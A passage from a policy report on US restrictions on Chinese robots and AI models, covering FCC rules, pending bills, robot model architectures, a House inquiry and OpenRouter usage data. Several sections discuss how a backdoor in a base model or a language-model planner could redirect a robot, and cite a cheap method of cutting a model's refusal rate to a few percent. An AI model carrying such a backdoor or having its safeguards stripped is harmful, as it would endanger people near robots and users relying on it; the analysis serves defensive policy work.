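A narrower proposal, the GUARD Act, got further and was included in the House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from China and other foreign adversaries, but would not cover robot dogs. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the act would probably have little practical effect because other rules, such as the ban on direct contracts with Unitree and other listed companies,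 already restrict what the Pentagon buys.

The negotiated bill has no section on humanoids in its procurement title, where the House had put the GUARD Act, or in its research title. The negotiators probably dropped the provision, though they could have moved it to another part of the bill.

### Whether any rule reaches the model

The FCC's definition of a robot mentions AI model weights as one kind of software that can control a covered machine, but this only helps to decide whether something is a robot. A delivery robot meets the definition whether it runs on Qwen or Meta's Llama, and the FCC then looks at its factories and parts. Even if free weights counted as a component, they would not affect the cost test, because they would add nothing to either side of the ratio.

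The origin of the software comes up only if a robot fails that test and its maker applies for a conditional approval. Sidley notes that the application must state where the maker designed the robot and where its onboard software comes from. So the startup in Texas would have to tell the Pentagon about a Chinese model if 60% of its robot's parts were American, but not if 67.5% were.

The table shows how each rule or proposal would treat a robot that an American company builds from mostly American parts.

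| Rule or proposal | What decides whether it applies | Robot running a Qwen-based model | Robot running a DeepSeek-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | Place of manufacture and cost of parts | Allowed | Allowed |
| American Security Robotics Act | Who manufactured or assembled the robot | Allowed | Allowed |
| GUARD Act | Whether a foreign adversary is behind the robot | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
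| Section 1532 of the 2025 defence law | Who developed the AI | Allowed unless the Pentagon issues guidance against it | Banned from Pentagon systems |
| DHS order of 2026 | Whether DeepSeek's models went into the product | Allowed | Very probably banned from civilian agencies |

The third row includes "probably" because of the wording of the proposal's heading, which Bill Sponsor gives as a ban on humanoid systems "produced, developed, or controlled by foreign adversaries". A strict official could argue that Alibaba partly developed a robot that uses its model, but the natural reading is that the words describe the whole robot.

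The only federal rules that can apply to the model inside an American robot are those written for software, and the firm bans among them name DeepSeek. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* reported in July that the administration was still deciding how to deal with Chinese software.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, from which the FCC's robot definition borrows, restricts software linked to China or Russia starting with the 2027 model year. A similar rule for robots could cover the weights of Chinese AI models wherever the robot was built, though officials would still have to decide whether an American company's heavily retrained version of Qwen counted as Chinese.

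### How a robot model is built

A company that wants a robot to fold laundry usually starts with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text what a shirt looks like and what "fold" means. One part of this model turns the camera image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them together with the written instruction.

The company then needs robot data. People usually produce it by steering robots through tasks while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. This is slow and expensive. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such data for the robot model in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024).

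Finally, an action module turns the vision-language model's internal numbers into movement. In π0, it starts with a random plan *A* for the next 50 moments and improves it in ten small steps:

*A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ + 0.1 × *v*(*A*ₖ, *o*)

Here *o* is the robot's visual input, its instruction and the current position of its joints, and *v* is the correction the module has learned to make. The module trains on real movements mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads back to the real movement. For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, each finished plan covers one second.

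The base model makes up most of the finished robot model. In π0, the vision-language model has about 3 billion parameters and the action module about 300 million, so roughly 90% of the parameters started out in another developer's model. Further training changes many of them, but some developers leave part of the base unchanged. NVIDIA's paper *GR00T N1* (2025), on a model for humanoid robots, describes keeping the language part fixed while training the rest.

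A backdoor in the base model would not automatically give whoever planted it control of the robot. They would have planted it before the action module existed, so they could not know how the module would convert the base model's output into movement. Once triggered, the backdoor would produce output unlike any the module was trained on, and the robot might freeze or flail. The researchers who made robots carry out chosen movements attacked the complete robot model, which someone who only publishes the base model cannot do.

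A backdoor is easier to create if the robot uses a language model as a planner. The planner writes the next step in words based on the scene, such as "put the cup in the sink", and a second model carries it out. A trigger that altered the written step would work much like a trigger in a chatbot, and the second model would carry out the altered step like any other. But the robot's maker can also log the written steps and check them with another program, which it cannot easily do with lists of internal numbers.

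### Whose models American companies build on

NVIDIA is the most important case because it gives its robot models to other companies. Its first GR00T model, released in March 2025, had no language model from China. Its base combined SmolLM2, a small language model from the American company Hugging Face, with an image model from Google.

NVIDIA announced that a later version, GR00T N1.6, would instead use Cosmos Reason, its own family of models for reasoning about physical scenes. NVIDIA's documentation describes Cosmos-Reason1-7B as a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the second generation of Cosmos Reason is based on Qwen3-VL. GR00T N1.6 uses what NVIDIA called an internal variant of Cosmos Reason, which very likely also descends from Qwen, though this is inferred from the rest of the family. An American robot maker that adopts such a model may think of it as NVIDIA's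 and never deal with Alibaba.

The change took less than a year, and NVIDIA could switch base models again just as quickly. A buyer therefore has to check the documentation for the exact version in its robot.

Other American developers chose American bases or did not name theirs.

| Robot model | Developer | Vision-language base |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | Stanford and other research groups | Built on Meta's Llama 2 |
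| π0 (2024) | Physical Intelligence | Google's PaliGemma |
| Helix (2025) | Figure | An open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, not named |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Google DeepMind | Google's Gemini 2.0 |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | NVIDIA | SmolLM2 with a Google image model |
| GR00T N1.6 (2025) | NVIDIA | A Cosmos Reason variant, very likely descended from Qwen |

Figure, which makes humanoid robots in California, introduced Helix in February 2025. By then, Alibaba and several other developers had released vision-language models about the size of the one in Helix, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about its origin from its size. All these models are also at least a year old, and a company can change the base model without changing the product's name.

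Very few robotics companies seem to have explained publicly whether they avoid Chinese models. A company's choice of base model is weak evidence of its policy. Black and colleagues, for example, chose PaliGemma for its convenient balance of size and performance and did not present the choice as a security measure. NVIDIA's open use of Qwen shows that a leading American supplier considered it acceptable in 2025. These examples are too few to show that American robot makers in general either depend on Chinese models or avoid them.

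### How a robot differs from a chatbot

A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but nobody can review a robot's plan when the robot makes a new one every second. If a chatbot writes an insecure line of code, a colleague might catch it the next day. A humanoid's bad output might swing its arm at someone's head.

The robot's maker can reduce this danger without knowing anything about the model. It can limit speed and force through a separate, simpler controller that the model cannot override, and add an emergency stop. These precautions protect people from mistakes as well as sabotage, but they would not stop a robot from doing the wrong thing within those limits, such as unlocking a door.

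Robots also record far more than most chatbots do. A user decides what to type into a chatbot, but a household robot films whatever is in front of it, including people who never agreed to use it. The incident with the 7,000 household robots suggests that poor security on the maker's servers can put this footage at risk even if nothing is wrong with the model inside.

A robot's Chinese base model may also be harder to replace than a chatbot's. The action module has learned to interpret one particular base's internal numbers, and a different base produces different ones. A company that wants to replace Qwen with Llama therefore has to retrain the action module and repeat its safety tests, though it can reuse its recorded demonstrations.

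Hardware also lasts longer than software. If a hospital bought a foreign-made robot in 2026 and kept it for ten years, it would still be using the robot about seven years after the FCC's guaranteed waiver for security updates ended. The FCC may well extend the waiver, as it did for drones and routers. If it doesn't, the robot's maker might not be allowed to repair it.

Defence customers give robot makers another reason to be cautious about Chinese models. A company that sells the same robot to warehouses and the Army would probably prefer to maintain one model for both. Because the Pentagon could extend its DeepSeek ban to Qwen, the company has to weigh Qwen's quality today against the cost of retraining its robots at short notice. It would also pass any such ban on to its model suppliers. A cautious company might choose an American base model for this reason alone, even if it thought the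 chance of a backdoor was negligible.

### Who gains from keeping Chinese robots out

American robot makers face strong Chinese competition. Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*, cites a Barclays estimate that Chinese companies have about 85% of the world market for humanoids. Unitree and its rival AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while American companies' exports were in the hundreds. A rule that keeps new Chinese robot models out of the United States helps American companies that cannot match their prices.

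Some supporters of the rule openly say that it protects American industry. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the listing primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. In a statement released by Senator Tom Cotton's office, Schumer mentions threats to privacy and to American research and industry. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, is more critical and suspects that Cotton and Schumer's bill is partly meant to protect American industries that have fallen behind.

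Unitree's security flaws are real even though American companies benefit from the restrictions. That benefit is still a reason to check whether the FCC's rule fits the security concern, and it fits only loosely. A German robot needs the Pentagon's approval although no Chinese law applies to its maker. A robot that a Chinese company built in Texas from American parts would not need approval, even if engineers in Hangzhou wrote all its software. Companies seeking approval must also promise American jobs and factory space, which do not make their robots harder to hack.

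If the rule applied only to robots made in China, a Chinese company could avoid it by moving final assembly to Vietnam. Officials can also check invoices for parts more easily than they can trace who wrote a robot's software. These are reasonable arguments for applying the broad version to Chinese companies wherever they build their robots, but they don't explain why a Japanese company should have to move its factory.

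The restrictions don't help all American companies either. If a startup buys its motors abroad, its robot may count as foreign, and the startup may not be able to afford what a large manufacturer can, which is to find American suppliers or at least hire lawyers to apply for an approval. Companies that use robots also lose, because they have fewer to choose from and will probably pay more.

University laboratories may lose the most relative to their size. Boston Dynamics, an American company, began selling its Spot robot dog in 2020 for $74,500, enough to buy eight of the most expensive version of Unitree's Go1. Spot is more capable, but a student testing a new method for robots to walk on stairs may not need it, and eight robots let eight students work at once. Much of what they learn, and the software they write, could later help American robot makers.

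These laboratories can still buy Chinese models that the FCC has already approved, so the effect will grow as those models age. Cotton and Schumer's bill could affect the laboratories sooner if its ban on spending federal money applied to research grants.

Cheap robots also help people find security flaws. The researchers who exposed Unitree's tunnel and Bluetooth flaw needed robots to take apart. If new Chinese robots become hard to get in the United States, fewer independent American researchers will be able to examine them, and the public will know less about the machines that the government considers most dangerous.

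## Proposals to restrict private use, and the case against them

No federal law forbids an ordinary American company from using DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. DHS and the Pentagon can impose conditions on their contractors, but a supermarket chain with no government contracts has to follow only the model's licence and the laws that apply to any software.

The legal risk of using a Chinese model can depend on how a company accesses it. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A hospital chain could break this rule by sending patient records to DeepSeek's API, but DeepSeek would not receive the records if the chain ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

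The federal government has used these models too. A government website used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The DHS order did not prohibit this because it names only DeepSeek.

### Four restrictions dropped in 2025

Some officials wanted to restrict private use as early as 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four plans.

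| Plan | Who considered it | Likely effect on a company running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Put several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List | Commerce Department | Small in law, but it might scare companies off |
| Publish an advisory about threats from Chinese labs | NSA and the National Cyber Director's office | None in law, but it would discourage use |
| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | White House | Close to a ban for cautious companies |
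| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | Commerce Department | Up to a complete ban, depending on the wording |

Putting a lab on the Entity List may not stop Americans from using its models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Axios reports that a designation would effectively cut off American access to a lab's models without a licence, but the list controls what Americans export to a company, and someone who downloads weights exports nothing. Sending valuable code to the company's API is riskier, because that could count as exporting technology.

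The hosting plan asked for something nobody can honestly provide. Testing cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, so a company could only guarantee its security by taking a gamble. Liability alone would have been more workable. Suppose a company saves $400,000 a year with a Chinese model, and a breach would cost it $20 million. Using the model pays only if the yearly chance of a breach caused by the model is below

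$400,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 2%.

A company that put the chance of a backdoor at 0.1% would keep the model, while one that put it at 5% would replace it. The government would not have to decide which estimate was right. But victims would have to show that the model caused the breach, which would be very hard if a backdoor produced mistakes that looked ordinary.

Officials who worried that regulation would hold back innovation killed all four plans.

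### What happened after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the effort. By then, officials who favoured restrictions had more influence, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios counts among the plans' main opponents, had left. Axios' sources mostly expected officials to apply pressure through purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public campaigns against companies that use Chinese models, rather than impose an outright ban. One source described a push to draw attention to "potential backdoors". Officials who oppose Chinese models for several reasons have an incentive to stress the danger that is hardest to disprove, so the credibility of such warnings depends on the evidence given for them.

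Within days, the administration was focusing on the copying of American models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but called large-scale covert distillation of American models unacceptable, and the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

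The White House's August framework for advanced AI lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. That seems right, since a voluntary scheme depends on developers wanting the American government's goodwill.

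In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that same week and spoke warmly of China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A harsher measure therefore looks unlikely in the short term.

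American officials have not restricted private use of Chinese AI models. AsiaOne reported more broadly that they have "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against" Chinese AI companies, which overlooks the DHS order and Zhipu's place on the Entity List.

### Copying is a different complaint

The government's most detailed public accusation against the Chinese developers is about copying. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the six developers of sending millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and training their own models on the answers. DeepSeek allegedly used this method for R1 and V3.

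American developers try to block such use, so the Chinese companies allegedly send their requests through many routes, including cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and grey-market services known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. Other software checks the quality of the answers in case the American company has started to sabotage them.

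Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for punishing Chinese firms. The ministry has a point about the technique, which the American agencies also call legitimate. The agencies object to the scale of the distillation, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime, although CyberScoop describes the distillation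 as illegal.

Copying harms the company whose model is copied, such as Anthropic, whereas a backdoor would harm the model's users, such as Airbnb. Either can occur without the other, so a copied model may be safe to use. Anthropic can find signs of copying in its account records, but those records don't show whether the finished model has a backdoor.

The advisory still gives buyers reason to think a backdoor slightly more likely. If a developer disguises its accounts, its other assurances are harder to believe. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which suggests some contact between the developers and the state, though awareness is much less than control.

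Accusations of copying may do more to restrict Chinese models than concern about backdoors. Sanctions for theft would not require proof that a model is dangerous, and they could still frighten American companies into dropping it.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would apply only to federal agencies, although it sounds like a general ban. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it on June 25, 2025, and a bipartisan pair introduced a House version.

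The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which also handles FASCSA orders, would have 60 days after enactment to list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would have to review the listed AI within 90 days of enactment. The White House budget office would have 180 days to publish the list, so an agency could decide to remove a product up to three months before its vendor could read the list. The council would update the list at least every 180 days. If it listed individual models instead of whole companies, a model released the day after an update could stay off the list for almost six months.

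A developer could get its AI removed from the list by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had made it. The bill has no procedure for removing a Chinese model, even if its developer can show that it passed every available security test.

Agencies could make exceptions for scientific research, for evaluation and testing, for counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and to protect mission-critical work. They would have to notify the budget office and Congress in writing.

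SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* says the bill would ban all use of Chinese AI in the government. But the bill's text directs agencies only to "review and consider" exclusion and removal, so an agency could consider removing Qwen and still keep it.

The drafting also leaves gaps. The bill defines "foreign adversary" as a country and separately defines a "foreign adversary entity", which includes companies based in such a country or at least 20% owned by its citizens or firms. But the instruction to make the list uses only the first term. Read literally, it covers AI made by the Chinese government but not AI made by Alibaba, which is surely not what the sponsors meant. The duty to review also covers AI "provided by" a listed entity. An American vendor that builds a help-desk tool on Qwen could argue that it provides the tool, not Alibaba.

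PolicySoup lists both the Senate and House versions of the *No Adversarial AI Act* as in committee. In 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi also proposed adding the list to a larger bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### The House committees' inquiry

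The joint report that two House committees published in November 2026 goes further than the bill, but it does not propose a general ban on private use either.

The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) shows that they were concerned from the start about the security of Chinese models and the copying of American ones. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

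Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and evaluation records from the three companies, and received briefings from them. The committees also held classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics, and consulted cybersecurity executives and developers of the most advanced AI models. Some of those developers lose customers to the Chinese models, so they had a commercial interest in the advice they gave. Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. The report also has a classified annex.

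Examples from three companies can show how a business comes to adopt a Chinese model, but not how common this is. The committees call their examples "illustrative, not exhaustive."

The finding most relevant to backdoors is the last of the five, that Chinese models are becoming more capable and that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The second part is well founded, but it is equally true of American models. The finding is therefore a reason to test all models better, and does not show that Chinese models are more likely to contain backdoors.

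Much of the committees' evidence concerns a different danger, the use of capable models by hackers and armies. They cite an estimate that someone could reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. The House Homeland Security Committee also describes breaches at South Korean banks in September and October by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. IANS reports that a Chinese military tender in July required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. This evidence is worrying, but barring companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop hackers or the Chinese military from using these models.

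### What the committees recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies.

The committees want a national programme to develop American open-weight models. The chairmen asked Trump to give the developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use the models. This would reduce reliance on Chinese models without a ban. It could also reduce the backdoor risk, if buyers have good reason to trust the American developers more.

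The committees also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. With these, a buyer of Cursor could have learned about the Moonshot model without waiting for an outsider to recognise it. The method depends on honest suppliers, because a company that renamed Kimi and left it off the list would be hard to catch.

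The strictest proposals would keep Chinese developers' models out of the government's own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, with few waivers. They would also ban these models from the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Under such a rule, a power company could presumably use Qwen to summarise customer complaints but not to help run its substations. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and they urge scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese labs.

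### Arguments for going further

The committees mainly argue that dependence can grow unnoticed until it is hard to undo. The suppliers can also change their terms. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

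The comparison with Huawei only partly fits. A telecoms company needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but downloaded weights keep working even if Moonshot stops supporting them, though the user could lose access to the next version. DoorDash estimated that switching models would take almost no time for most uses and up to six months for one model, which would be much easier than replacing radio equipment across rural America.

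Contractors are a harder problem because, as Just Security points out, code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. A rule that covers only contract work would miss code written years earlier with a Chinese model, but banning all private use would be an expensive way to catch it. Contractors could instead inspect the outside code they rely on, which would also catch mistakes made by American models and by people.

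The case for special treatment is stronger for critical infrastructure because other people bear much of the harm. If a power company chooses a cheap model that helps cause a blackout, the company loses some revenue, but hospitals and households may lose far more. The company therefore has too little reason to pay for a safer alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). He expects companies and utilities to choose low costs over security.

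### Whether a ban would work

Opponents often reply that a ban is unenforceable. The weights are on many websites and file-sharing networks, and the government cannot recall the copies that people already have. A company can run the models on a computer with no internet connection. After enough further training, it may be hard to say whether a model is still Chinese.

This objection is convincing about hackers but less so about large companies. Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and employees who might report it, so it would probably obey a ban even if the government couldn't inspect its servers. A ban could therefore protect many ordinary users from a possible backdoor while doing almost nothing about misuse.

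A ban on private use would also affect many people with no connection to China. Fedasiuk, who supports other restrictions, warns that a broad prohibition could cover thousands of derivative models. Thomson Reuters, for example, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has substantially retrained and runs on its own infrastructure. A ban would have to specify how much retraining makes a model American, though retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor.

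### Free-speech law

A general ban would probably be challenged in court. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because people can't read them the way they read code, but researchers do publish and study them. Americans also have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda.

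The government would cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China could obtain data about TikTok's American users. The same reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but not a ban on running DeepSeek's weights on an American server, which sends no data to China. For that ban, the government would need another reason, such as the chance of a backdoor, and a judge might require more than a claim that one may exist.

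The government would find a ban on private use harder to defend if it cited propaganda as a reason, because courts are most suspicious of laws that target speech for its viewpoint. A Just Security article proposes that standards for trustworthy models cover "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A buyer can reasonably test for that, but a law that banned a model for repeating Beijing's opinions would invite a strong First Amendment challenge.

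Another problem is that the powers officials would most likely use may not cover AI models. Most sanctions, and the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, rely on a 1977 emergency-powers law. Congress later barred presidents from using it to regulate imports of information or "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers model weights.

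These objections are much weaker against rules for agencies and contractors, because the government has wide freedom to choose the software it uses for its own work.

### Costs and competition

A ban would be expensive for some companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half by running models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi, even as its use of AI grew. Returning to its old mix of models at the old prices would more than double its bill, because it now uses more AI. American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron could limit the increase, but the best of them ranked only tenth in a comparison that the House committees cite.

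OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the companies that benefit most from restrictions on private use. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An Axios source said such labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models.

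Sacks exaggerates if he means that a ban on Chinese models would end open-source competition, because American open models would remain legal. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so competition would suffer for a while. The opponents of restrictions have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that companies should use excellent open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

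These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check over classified briefings and competitors' private tests, but they don't establish whether the models are safe.

### Testing, disclosure and limits by use

Several proposals would restrict Chinese models more than current law does, without banning them. A plan published in Just Security begins with fast public testing. Its author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The author estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year. The results would become voluntary standards, which cloud providers and large customers would adopt first and the government could later write into contracts. Commerce could then restrict particular models, developers or uses.

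Faster testing would help American buyers, who may assume that a large cloud provider has already checked the models it offers. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model specifically. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

However, the plan is too optimistic about backdoors, which it lists among the things that testers can measure. Testers can measure how often a model obeys hidden instructions in an email, but for backdoors they can only report that certain scanners found nothing. The article also claims that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards, but GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

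The disclosure plan that Reuters reported would probably do little for security. From a notice on Airbnb's website, a guest would learn that the company uses Qwen, but not whether Alibaba can see the guest's messages. Airbnb says the few Chinese models it uses run only through American-based providers, a detail that a simple label would leave out. Fedasiuk suggests AI services should instead disclose where they process and store data, and who can access it. A company that buys software also needs to know the software's base model, particularly if the company has federal customers.

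Fedasiuk also proposes stricter rules for federal contractors and anyone handling sensitive government information, who could not use AI that processes data on servers in China or accessible from there. These rules are aimed mainly at data access, since they would block DeepSeek's API but allow its weights on an isolated American server. The House committees' proposal would exclude those weights as well. The choice between the two depends on how likely a backdoor is and how good the alternatives are. Even a small chance of one may justify paying more for another model in software that helps control a power station, but probably not in a tool that drafts replies about late food deliveries.

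## How widely Chinese models are used, and what exclusion costs their makers

Chinese open-weight models process roughly two-thirds of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers one account for many companies' AI models. But open-weight models from all countries account for only about a quarter of the money spent there, and some of that goes to whoever runs the model, not to its developer. Keeping Chinese models out of the federal government therefore costs their makers little directly, perhaps $10 million a year. The makers would lose more if contractors, banks and other private companies dropped the models too.

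### What the usage figures count

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from 31% to 78% over that year. ifeng Tech's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same data, adds that seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese. Those seven had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks. Their share of all tokens in late November was therefore about

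0.78 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68.

This is approximate, because the two percentages cover slightly different periods.

Chinese news outlets report a simpler weekly comparison. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to November 22, and American models processed 19 trillion. But these totals include only the nine most-used models. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so about 38% went to models outside the top nine.

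Yicai Global also warns that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. The omissions are large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion in the last full week of November, or about 36 trillion a day, which is less than Fireworks alone was processing three months earlier.

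OpenRouter's customers may not be typical either. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that they can change models by editing one line of code. That probably attracts people who shop around on price. Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to AI agents, which resend their earlier instructions and results to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. If agents use cheap Chinese models more than people do, those models' share of tokens overstates the share of tasks they perform.

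Download counts capture some of the private use that OpenRouter misses. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees put the Chinese share at 41% of downloads from the leading model-sharing site over the preceding year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, but only for popular new models in 2025. Neither figure measures use after the download. A single download might be a student trying a model once or Airbnb using Qwen to serve millions of guests. Automated systems can also download the same file repeatedly.

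Visits to chatbot websites give a lower figure. RAND (2026) found that Chinese models' share of visits worldwide rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. Visits to American chatbots also kept rising, so DeepSeek seems to have added new use more than it drew users away from them. The Chinese models gained most in developing countries and countries close to China, where American purchasing rules have little influence.

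| Measure | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, late November 2026 | About 68% for Chinese open-weight models | Private servers, most cloud use, developers' own APIs |
| OpenRouter spending, 2026 | About a quarter for open-weight models from all countries | The same, and how much the developer receives |
| Downloads, year to November 2026 | 41% Chinese | Whether anyone used the model, and how much |
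| Chatbot website visits, early 2025 | 13% Chinese | Models inside other products, and everything since |

None of these figures measures Chinese models' share of AI use in the United States. A product like Composer 2 makes that share even harder to measure, because no statistics count its users as users of a Moonshot model. IANS notes that spending is also a poor measure of it.

### Where "1% to 30%" came from

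Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models went from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The numbers match those in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the study covers only OpenRouter data. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of 13% over the year.

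Most of the world's AI use in 2025 went through ChatGPT, Google's products and other services that OpenRouter does not track. The popular version of the claim is therefore wrong to present OpenRouter's figures as worldwide, and it also relies on the highest weeks instead of a representative period. The best single figure for 2025 is 13%, and it applies only to OpenRouter.

Quoting 30% as OpenRouter's current figure would now understate the Chinese share there, which has more than doubled. It is unknown whether use elsewhere grew as fast.

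### What a billion tokens cost

The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. Cuts in list prices explain little of this. ifeng Tech attributes 33% of the fall to cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse at a lower price), 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and only about 3% to new models with lower prices.

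OpenRouter's shares of tokens and spending allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of model. In late November, closed models handled 22% of tokens. If they took 74% of spending, the average prices per million tokens were

closed: $0.14 × 0.74 ÷ 0.22 ≈ $0.47

open-weight: $0.14 × 0.26 ÷ 0.78 ≈ $0.047.

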